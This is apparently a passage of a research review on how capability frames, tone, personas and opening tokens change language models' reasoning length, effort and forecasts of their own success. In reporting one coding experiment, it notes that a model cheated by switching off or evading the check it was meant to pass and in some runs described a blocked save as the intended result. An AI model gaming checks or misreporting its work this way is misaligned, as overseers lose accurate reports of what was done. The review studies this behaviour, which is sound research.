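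| Puzzle | Context anxiety, before and after filtered training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after filtered training | Accuracy of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 0.05, 0.02 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 0.28, 0.12 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 0.63, 0.34 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5×5 grid | not reported | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

The training clearly reduced the worried remarks, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. With 30 problems per size, the trained model solved two more problems at 5 disks and one more at 7 disks. The 7-disk result is the most informative, because the rate of context anxiety fell by almost half and the model still failed nearly every time. Most of those failures must have had another cause. Users also wait longer for a wrong answer, because the trained model's failed attempts ran to as many as 38,000 tokens.

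Filtering seems to matter at 5 disks, where the filtered version solved 25 problems and the control solved 14. On the grids, though, the control achieved most of the improvement, so that gain came mainly from training on correct reasoning. The study reports no token estimates for the trained model, so we don't know whether the training corrected a mistaken estimate or just taught the model not to mention length.

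### Two informal experiments

Two experiments by independent researchers, neither of them peer-reviewed, help to separate a low estimate from the decision to stop.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to solve twelve multiplications without tools, with numbers ranging from 3 to 14 digits. It estimated a 92% chance of solving the first problem and less than 0.5% for those with 8 or more digits. With a plain prompt, it solved four and then gave up, calling the rest essentially impossible. Adding "Don't doubt yourself" left the score at four, and adding that another copy of the model had solved all twelve raised it to six or seven. When the prompt required it to attempt every problem using two methods whose results had to match, it solved all twelve.

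The author sees a cycle in which low confidence reduces effort and so leads to failure. But in the condition with the perfect score, the model did the work even though it put its chances on the hard problems below 1%, so the instructions to finish and check apparently mattered more than confidence. The evidence is thin, with four runs per condition, one of which the author discarded as an outlier. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also did better than they had predicted, but they often gave answers without showing any working, so they may have used a hidden calculator.

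Giving a model a procedure doesn't always help. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as they did without it. The multiplication prompt may have worked better because it required a check that could catch mistakes.

The second experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that writes no reasoning trace. The model had to set up an automatic check on a small software project, fix any errors the check found, and save the result. The researchers varied the number of errors already in the code and ran the model 100 times for each error count.

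| Errors in the code | Runs that quit without saving | Quitting runs that changed no code | Median steps before quitting | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 22 |

Cheating, which meant getting around the check (for example, by switching it off), showed no clear trend, but the experiment could only have detected a difference of at least about 19 percentage points. Effort fell sharply. The model was given the full list of errors, but it seemed to react to their number and never estimated how long they would take to fix.

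The researchers then changed only the grading for the version with 258 errors. When the model was told that only a complete solution would earn credit, it began a proper repair in 1 run out of 100. When it was told that each fixed error would earn credit, it did so in 41. It cheated in 12 runs under each grading rule. The number of errors was the same in both conditions, so the model's judgment of that number can't alone have determined whether it tried. The credit for a partial result also mattered.

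### False and correct low estimates

A low estimate is correct if the model would probably fail even when made to try under the same limits, and false if it would probably succeed. A transcript may not show which it is. Users should want a model to stop when its low estimate is correct, because this spares them a long wait for a wrong answer. In the coding experiment, each run allowed 100 steps, which was too few to fix all 258 errors, so under all-or-nothing grading there was little point in starting. But in some runs the model then described the blocked save as the intended result, when it should have said that the errors were still there.

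A model's low estimate can be correct even when it has enough tokens to finish. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of correctly listing all 4,095 moves for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵, or about 1.7%. A model that called the task hopeless would be right, even if it gave length as the reason.

Researchers can also mistake a correct estimate for a failure. Shojaee and colleagues included a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat for three. Lawsen pointed out that it has no solution with six or more pairs, so a model that correctly identified it as unsolvable scored zero, the same as one that made a mistake. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. A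 model that judged difficulty by the number of pairs would therefore attempt the five-pair puzzle and give up on the 100-pair one, even though the latter is easier.

False low estimates are hard to notice. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model faces 100 tasks and attempts only those where it rates its chance of success above 50%.

| Number of tasks | Model's rating | Tasks it would pass if it tried | What it does |
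|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 36 | Attempts them |
| 30 | 30% | 21 | Skips them |
| 30 | 10% | 3 | Skips them |

The model passes 36 of the 40 tasks it attempts, but it could have passed 60. Of the 24 it missed, 21 are in the middle group, where its rating is far too low. The 90% success rate on attempted tasks makes its ratings look slightly low but basically sound. Counting skipped tasks as failures gives the middle group a score of zero, which makes the low rating seem justified.

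Correcting the middle rating to 70% would raise the number of passes to 57, though the success rate on attempted tasks would fall to 81%. Forcing the model to attempt every task would then add only three passes and 27 failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do, which is little for a program that a test can check in seconds and a lot for medical advice that nobody checks. To find out which ratings are wrong, a developer could make the model attempt ten random tasks from each skipped group. On average, it would pass seven from the middle group and one from the last.

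## Separating belief about capability from style, role and implied instructions

Suppose a reasoning model writes 2,100 tokens on a geometry problem when the prompt calls it good at geometry and 1,800 when the prompt calls it bad. At least five explanations fit this gap. The most obvious is that calling the model bad at geometry made it less confident, so it tried less. The next table covers this explanation and four others, with the best evidence for each and a prediction that the other four don't make.

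| Explanation | Strongest case | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-like state: the model works from a lower estimate of its own ability | Models trained on incapable reactions declined more questions that they could answer | A record of the model's own correct answers weakens the effect, but the same record attributed to another model doesn't |
| Role: the model writes as someone bad at geometry would | As a two-year-old, Vicuna won less at the slot machines, although every answer was a single token | Length follows the character's habits, so a stubborn novice gets a longer trace than one who gives up easily |
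| Implied instruction: the model takes the frame as a hint about how much work the user wants | The futility prefix shortened answers, and it advised the model not to try hard | The effect disappears once the prompt states how much work to do |
| Information about difficulty: the model treats the problem as harder or easier | Harder problems get longer traces | A low frame lengthens the trace, and saying that a similar model fails at geometry does so just as well |
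| Surface style: the model reacts to tone, register or prompt length | Passages of Shakespeare halved one model's reasoning on mathematics problems | A sentence with the same tone and length has the same effect even if it isn't about ability |

The case for a belief-like state is strong mainly because the effect was fairly specific to competence. When Wu and colleagues trained models on negative instead of positive reactions about competence, the models chose "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often. For reactions about worth or connection, the difference was −0.6 to 7.4 points, and it was smaller than the difference for competence in each of the five sets of trained models. On the inventory, the effect of the trained beliefs also remained after controlling for valence and similarity, but the effect of persona prompts mostly didn't. The evidence therefore supports a belief-like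 explanation much more for training than for a single sentence in a prompt.

Information about difficulty probably matters most on hard problems. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that, among fairly easy questions, two models wrote more on those they found harder, but on very hard questions length no longer increased reliably with difficulty. If a model can't judge how hard a problem is, a remark about its difficulty gives the model more new information.

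The same statement about capability can imply opposite instructions. For example, "You often get these wrong" could imply "so check your work" or "so don't spend long on it".

### Tone

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave four models the same 570 multiple-choice questions with each of seven prefixes, ranging from flattery to a threat. Each prefix was 18 to 25 words long, and the system prompt always included an instruction to reason step by step. The percentages in the next table are calculated from average output tokens over ten runs.

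| Model | Longest answers compared with shortest | Range of accuracy, in points | Flattering compared with very polite prefix | Very rude compared with rude prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +30% | 1.2 | +2% | +17% |
| GPT-5 nano | +15% | 0.8 | 0% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +30% | 2.5 | +4% | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +80% | 3.0 | −2% | +10% |

Answer length varied much more than accuracy. (Kumar and Dobariya divide by the length of the longest answers instead of the shortest, so their figures are 13% to 44%.) But the prefixes differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude prefix asked for no extra text, the threatening one for an instant answer, and the neutral one for a single letter. Only the flattering and very polite prefixes gave no hint about how long or careful the answer should be.

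The flattering and very polite prefixes are useful to compare because the flattering one is also an extreme high frame, calling the model a "flawless, brilliant system", while the very polite one doesn't mention ability. Response lengths under the two prefixes differed by less than 4% in every model, which suggests that the praise itself had very little effect. However, the comparison uses only one sentence of each kind, and a model might respond differently to a more believable claim.

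The very rude prefix is a low frame of sorts, since it includes a question about whether the model is "completely stupid". All four models gave longer answers with it than with the rude prefix. Both prefixes include a claim that the question is easy and a demand for a quick answer without commentary, so the insult may have lengthened the answers. But the very rude prefix also includes a warning not to mess up, which could work as an instruction to check.

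Studies disagree on the direction of tone's effects. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a gap of two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found mostly the opposite. In 27 of its 36 comparisons involving very rude prompts, the neutral or very polite version scored higher, though the differences were small and never significant for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) associates polite prompts with answers about 14 tokens shorter, but all three courteous prefixes in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment produced longer answers than the neutral one. Because there is no known effect of tone to subtract from the effect of a frame, a researcher has to vary tone within the same experiment.

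Prompt length needs similar care, because irrelevant text can shorten reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue nearly finished reasoning traces, adding 128 irrelevant tokens to the prompt raised the share that ended within the next 64 tokens from 21% to 26%. Reasoning traces also seem more sensitive than ordinary answers. A long irrelevant passage shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output by 53% with reasoning on and by 19% with it off. Results from older models without a separate trace may therefore understate how much wording affects newer ones.

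### The first word of a reasoning trace

A frame could also change the length of the output just by changing how the model begins. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of the models' reasoning traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To", and those that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference remained when the researchers chose the first word themselves, so it didn't arise only because the models began harder problems with "Okay".

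They then took traces that were 200 tokens long, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. The next table shows how many reasoning tokens followed on 500 competition mathematics problems, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | "To" or "First" kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3,343 (78.5%) | 1,968 (76.4%) | 266 (62.8%) | 2,260 (70.9%) |
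| Qwen-7B | 2,796 (88.6%) | 2,278 (88.2%) | 240 (71.3%) | 1,104 (79.9%) |
| Llama-8B | 3,101 (81.4%) | 2,368 (80.8%) | 278 (53.4%) | 1,992 (66.8%) |

Changing the opening word from "To" or "First" to "Okay" made the rest of the reasoning trace five to eight times as long and raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Changing it from "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" shortened the rest of the trace by between a fifth and two fifths, but lowered accuracy by at most about two points. On programming problems, this second kind of swap shortened the trace by only 5% to 13%.

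The first word continued to matter because the models kept attending to it. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Liu and colleagues found that the first word affected predictions mainly at a small share of later positions. When they blocked attention from those positions to the first word, the difference in length between traces starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

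None of these four words relates to ability. If a low frame made a model begin with "Okay" more often, its traces could become much longer without any change in how it assessed itself. Researchers who test frames should therefore record the first word of each trace.

The right opening can also raise accuracy by more than extra length explains. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. When they made Olmo-3-7B start its answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on the same 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, and its average answer grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Some other openings produced answers about twice that long, but with lower accuracy than when the model chose its own opening.

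One random opening raised the average length to 11,540 tokens and lowered accuracy to 33.3%, but 34% of its answers hit the limit of 31,744 tokens. Those answers account for about 10,800 tokens of the average. The answers that finished averaged roughly 1,100 tokens, about the same as without a fixed opening, while finished answers after "Okay" averaged about 1,900. The extra length after the random opening therefore came mostly from answers that ran on until they were cut off, so this comparison can't show what more reasoning would have achieved.

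Two other comparisons are stronger evidence that length wasn't the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same number of tokens, the "Okay" opening did better than no fixed opening at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Matching a single answer that began with "Okay" also took a majority vote over nine ordinary answers, which used 6.7 times as many tokens. The answers differed in content too, with phrases that signal checking appearing in 97% of those that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

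The researchers traced the effect to Olmo's training data, where 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage begin with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training stage. Accuracy when starting an answer with "Chicken" was then 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited version. A similar replacement made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step".

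"You are brilliant at this" could likewise lead a model to produce the kind of text that usually followed such sentences in training, without the model concluding anything about itself. It is uncertain how far this applies to the assistants people use. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B and didn't test openings on models with the long, multi-stage training that commercial assistants receive.

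### Longer answers and broken instructions

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, compared answers with and without a persona. They collected real conversations in which users had asked a chatbot to answer as, for example, a data scientist, and wrote a second version of each request without the role. Both versions had the same one to three added constraints, such as a ban on commas or a limit of exactly eight sentences. Eight models answered both versions and continued each conversation for up to five turns, with another model playing the user. A program checked the constraints, and Qwen3.5-397B graded other qualities from 1 to 5 using checklists written without reference to the role.

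| Model | All constraints met, no persona | All constraints met, persona | Change in expert depth (1–5) | Change in procedural completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
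| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

Every model followed the constraints less often with a persona, by 17 to 30 percentage points. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find salary information in German text and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an introduction and notes, which contained four commas in total, and said that the pattern had none.

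Ji and colleagues report that answers with a persona were systematically longer, most of all in the Qwen models, but they don't give separate word counts for the two conditions. The gains in expert depth were also largest in the Qwen models. Judges from three other companies agreed on the direction of the gains for one of those models, although Claude Opus 4.8 found almost none in expert depth (0.05 points). The comparison is also less controlled after the first turn, because the model that played the user received the persona in both conditions and may have brought some of the role into the supposedly neutral conversations.

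These personas imply expertise, but they also indicate what kind of answer the user wants. Someone who asks for a data scientist's view probably expects methods and caveats. The study measures the effect of the whole request, and a claim of ability is only one part of it.

### Length as a mediator

If graders reward longer answers, the gains in expert depth might only reflect length. To check this for the Qwen models, Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs in which the persona answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other. They also used a regression to estimate the score difference that would remain if the two answers were equally long.

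| Quality (1–5) | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The persona changed the length of the answers, and length may then have changed the score, which makes length a mediator. Adjusting for length is routine when it is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Length can't be a confounder here because the researchers decided which prompts had a persona before any answer existed.

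A pair of equations shows what the adjustment does. Let R be 1 with a persona and 0 without, M the logarithm of the answer's length, and Y its score:

M = a₀ + aR + e₁

Y = c₀ + dR + bM + e₂

Here a is the effect of the persona on length, b is the effect of length on the score, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of d + ab. For expert depth, the total is 0.965 and the regression estimate of d is 0.357. The remaining 0.608, or 63% of the total, would then come through length.

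The total effect is the change a user gets by adding the persona. The direct effect, d, is the change the user would get if the persona left the length unchanged. Both are real effects, but d can mislead anyone interested in effort. Suppose a high frame makes a model check its answer, which takes 300 tokens and fixes some mistakes. Adjusting for length could remove most or all of the improvement, so the frame would seem useless even though it made the model work harder.

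The estimate of d is also less reliable than the estimate of the total effect. The persona was randomly assigned, which makes the total effect trustworthy, but length was not, and other factors affect both length and quality. For example, a model that finds the right approach at once may write a shorter and better answer than one that gets lost.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. Instructing models to reason at greater length lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions with genuinely uncertain answers. But when the analysis used the number of steps the models actually took, which nobody had assigned, the effect changed sign. It turned negative again when the analysis used only the variation in steps that came from the instruction. (The drop in accuracy was clear in three Qwen models but not in every model tested.)

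Matching has a related problem, because it keeps only the pairs in which the persona hardly changed the length. Some of the constraints fixed the number of words or sentences, and such requests are probably overrepresented among the matched pairs. The 0.459 describes the effect on those requests and may not apply to the others. (The paper's discussion quotes the regression results, 0.357 and 0.205, as if they came from the matched pairs.)

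The small loss on unsupported details disappears with either method of adjusting for length. Ji and colleagues reasonably interpret it as a result of the extra elaboration, but it still affects users, since they get the longer answer. Length doesn't seem to explain any of the failure to follow constraints. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of meeting a constraint with and without a persona, was 0.124 before the adjustment and 0.127 after it.

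Assigning the mediator is safer than adjusting for it. For instance, to test whether a frame works through the first word of the trace, a researcher could choose that word at random under both frames. If the frames still produce different results when the first word is the same, that word can't fully explain the difference.

### A factorial experiment

An experiment to isolate the effect of a claim about ability would need to vary four factors: the claim (high, low or none), which model it describes (the one being tested or another), whether the prompt specifies how much work to do, and tone. Crossing them gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of prompt. Every prompt would first introduce a made-up model called Lumen as another language model of similar general ability, so that conditions don't differ in whether they mention Lumen.

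| Claim | About the model itself | About the other model |
|---|---|---|
| High | You are very good at geometry problems, and you solve most of them correctly. | Lumen is very good at geometry problems, and it solves most of them correctly. |
| Low | You are very bad at geometry problems, and you answer most of them wrongly. | Lumen is very bad at geometry problems, and it answers most of them wrongly. |
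| None | You are often given geometry problems, and you receive most of them in English. | Lumen is often given geometry problems, and it receives most of them in English. |

All six sentences have 14 words, but the researcher would also need to check that they have the same number of tokens for each model tested. A separate sentence could set the tone, such as "It is a real pleasure to be writing to you today", with "nuisance" replacing "pleasure" in the cold version. Unlike the rude prefixes in Kumar and Dobariya's study, neither version contains a request for a short answer.

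The effort instruction could be "Reason for as long as the problem needs, and then check your answer once." Prompts without it would instead include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about where the problem was published. Personas often made models break explicit constraints, so the researcher should also verify that the models checked their answers.

The choice of tasks and models matters too. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model solved some of the time, so problems that the model solves in 20% to 80% of attempts would be a sensible choice. The developer's effort setting should stay the same throughout. Its influence varies widely between models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), changing the setting made traces up to six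 times as long for GPT-OSS-120B but at most 1.5 times as long for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model barely responds to the setting, a null result for a frame would be hard to interpret.

The basic regression for the number of reasoning tokens, L, is

ln L = β₀ + β₁G + β₂B + β₃S + β₄(G × S) + β₅(B × S) + β₆E + β₇T + t + w + ε.

G is 1 for a high claim, B is 1 for a low claim, and both are 0 for the neutral sentence. S is 1 when the sentence describes the model itself and 0 when it describes Lumen. E marks the effort instruction, and T marks the warm tone. The terms t and w allow for differences between tasks and between wordings, and ε is the remaining error.

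β₁ is the effect of hearing that Lumen is good at geometry, and β₄ is the additional effect when the same claim is about the model itself. β₂ and β₅ do the same for the low claim. The self-specific effect of a high frame compared with a low one is β₄ − β₅. It equals the high–low gap in log length for claims about the model minus the same gap for claims about Lumen.

The next table uses invented numbers to show why the second gap matters. Each number is a typical trace length in tokens (a geometric mean, to match the logarithms).

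| Invented result | Model called good | Model called bad | Lumen called good | Lumen called bad | β₄ − β₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 1,800 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 0 |
| B | 2,100 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.15 |
| C | 2,100 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 0.30 |

An experiment without Lumen would show the same 17% gap in all three cases. In A, the gap is the same whichever model is described as good or bad at geometry, so the model may just be reacting to positive and negative words. In B, only claims about the model itself have an effect. In C, the model writes more after reading that a similar model fails, as it would if it took the remark as a sign of difficulty. A claim about the model itself has the opposite effect and is strong enough to outweigh this, so the self-specific difference is 35%, about twice the gap measured without Lumen.

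The neutral sentences help show which frame produces the self-specific effect. Suppose that in B the neutral sentence gives 2,080 tokens when it is about the model and 2,000 when it is about Lumen. Then β₄ is ln(2,100/2,080) − ln(2,000/2,000), or 0.01, and β₅ is ln(1,800/2,080) − ln(2,000/2,000), or −0.14. Nearly all of the effect comes from the low frame, which shortens the trace by about 13%.

Even a clear self-specific effect wouldn't establish a belief-like state, because it could come from an implied instruction, which is also addressed to the model. "You answer most of them wrongly" hints at what the user wants from this model, while a remark about Lumen doesn't. To test this, the researcher would fit the regression separately to prompts with and without the effort instruction. If the 0.15 in case B were an average of 0.26 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, most of the effect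 would probably have come from an implied instruction. The effort instruction mustn't force all traces to nearly the same length, though, since that would hide any effect of the frame, whatever its cause.

Role-playing would also be self-specific, and it could persist despite the effort instruction. Two additions, based on the predictions in the first table, would help separate it from a belief-like state. The first would keep the low claim but vary the character's habits ("and you keep trying for a long time" or "and you give up quickly"). If response length followed the habits, the model would probably be role-playing. The second would show the model ten geometry problems with correct solutions, described either as its own earlier work or as Lumen's. If the low claim works through the model's estimate of its own ability, its effect should weaken more when the solutions are described as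 the model's own.

The experiment takes a modest amount of compute, but it needs many wordings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the log length of traces on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.5. Running 200 tasks once under each of the 24 kinds of prompt gives 4,800 traces, or 800 for each combination of claim and target. The standard error of β₄ − β₅ would then be 0.5 × √(4/800), or about 0.035, so the experiment would detect a difference of 0.10 about 80% of the time.

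But if the wordings also differ from each other by a standard deviation of 0.06, and each combination has only six of them, they add a separate error of 0.06 × √(4/6), or about 0.05. The smallest difference the experiment could detect with the same reliability would then rise to 0.17. More tasks wouldn't reduce the error from the wordings, but using 24 wordings for each combination would reduce it to about 0.025. This would require no extra traces, because the researcher could spread the wordings over the same 200 tasks.

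## What framing effects imply for a model's reports about its own competence

An experiment on capability frames can record the model's forecasts of its own success as well as its traces. Before each problem, the researcher asks the model how likely it is to succeed, and later compares the forecasts with the results. If calling the model bad at geometry lowers its forecasts, the researcher should then check whether it also solves fewer problems.

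Developers would like to use a model's forecasts of its own success to decide which tasks an AI agent should attempt and which it should pass to a stronger model or a person. That only works if the forecasts depend more on the task than on the wording of the prompt.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that it passes about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate, and a negative value means underconfidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Researchers usually call this the AUROC. Random forecasts score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

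Suppose a model passes three tasks after forecasting a 90%, 80% and 60% chance of success, and fails two after forecasting 70% and 50%. Its average forecast is 70% and its success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. The success has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A frame that moves all forecasts by the same amount changes the model's overconfidence but not its discrimination. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast, for example, would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same. A model that answered 60% every time would also have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its forecasts would be useless for choosing between tasks.

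### How good forecasts are without a capability frame

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

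These forecasts were too high even though the prompt urged caution, warning that a wrong prediction would lead to "a very costly mistake". The researchers switched off reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its trace before giving the forecast. The results may not hold for models that can reason before forecasting.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used a more neutral prompt. It compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmarks were TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each model saw only the task description before making its forecast. Each average forecast in the next table is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

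| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, the models' average forecasts are within 9 points of each other, while their success rates differ by up to 31 points. GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated there mainly because it succeeds more often, since its forecasts are no lower than the small models'.

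The study reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), but it doesn't report discrimination. Lower Brier scores are better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. If each model had forecast its own average success rate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. All three therefore scored worse than they would have with a constant forecast, although a model would need a record of its results to calculate that constant.

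The gap is larger still in a study of coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its patches worked. The average estimate and actual success rate were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude.

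The reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before work started did slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after a review of the patch, but the patch failed.

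Estimates made during the work are no more reliable. When a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read records of unfinished attempts, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below the actual success rate. The estimates fell slightly more on attempts that later succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A developer who stopped an attempt whenever the estimate dropped would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed at least as often as ones that were going to fail.

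Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked agents to estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The results may differ because of the models, or because these agents estimated their own chances while the other study used a reviewer. The wording may also matter, since the other study's prompt told the reviewer to consider signs of confusion.

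### Whether models act on their forecasts

A biased forecast does more harm if the model acts on it. To test whether models do so, Barkan and colleagues offered them a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. Half of the tasks were ones that every model in the original experiment could solve, and the other half were ones that none could. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

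Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them well in one respect, since by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers and its profits had risen. It didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve, so the profit came from accepting fewer. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. After failing half of the time, every model still gave an average forecast above 50%. (The system prompt described an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, so the models that adjusted may partly have been following that hint.)

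The decisions matched the forecasts closely. For each level of profit, the researchers looked for the cutoff that best separated the forecasts on accepted contracts from those on declined ones, and these cutoffs accounted for nearly all of the decisions. They then treated the cutoff p as the point at which the model didn't mind either way,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value to the model of having w dollars. Solving this for one dollar after another gave each model a curve that rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent. The curves also showed that all the models were averse to risk.

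A model that maximized average profit would accept a task only when its forecast chance of success, p, was above 50%, since the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. If it forecasts 75% for a task it has a 40% chance of solving, accepting is rational given the forecast, which implies an average gain of $0.50, but the model will actually lose $0.20 on average.

Barkan and colleagues take the match between forecasts and decisions as support for the idea that models report their confidence reliably. The match could also come from the required format, which put the forecast directly before the decision in the same reply. The decision may have followed from the number just written, whatever produced that number. Under either explanation, a capability frame that moves the forecast could also change which tasks the model takes on.

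### What wording does to the reports

Several experiments have shifted models' reports about their competence by changing the wording of the prompt, though none told the model plainly that it was good or bad at the task. The closest is *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o how many questions they could answer correctly in sets of ten science questions. The researchers then repeated this with an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. For all three models, the expert raised the estimate relative to accuracy and the layman lowered it.

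Xu and colleagues describe accuracy as relatively consistent across the personas but don't report it for each one, so we can't tell whether it moved by one point or by five. A small change would fit the earlier results on education personas, where accuracy varied by about 3.5 points across the whole range from uneducated to graduate.

Another problem is that the study used different prompts to measure accuracy and confidence. To measure accuracy, it told the model "You are a layman", or assigned it another role. To measure confidence, it described someone called A in that role and asked how many questions A could answer. A low number is a sensible estimate for a real layman, so the result doesn't show that the model misjudged itself. The study's experiment with demographic personas avoids this problem because it addressed the model as "you" both times. In that experiment, Llama and Claude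 underestimated their accuracy for every combination of race, gender and age. Their estimates were lower for some groups than for others, although their accuracy differed very little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less between groups.

Even without a persona, the way researchers asked for confidence changed GPT-4o's estimate of its own accuracy. On 100 difficult factual questions, it estimated that it had 78% right when it answered ten at a time and gave its estimate in the same reply. When asked in a separate prompt only how many it could answer, it estimated 25%. The model's knowledge was the same and its accuracy was 36% both times, so the second estimate was closer.

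#### Reviewing the same patch with different instructions

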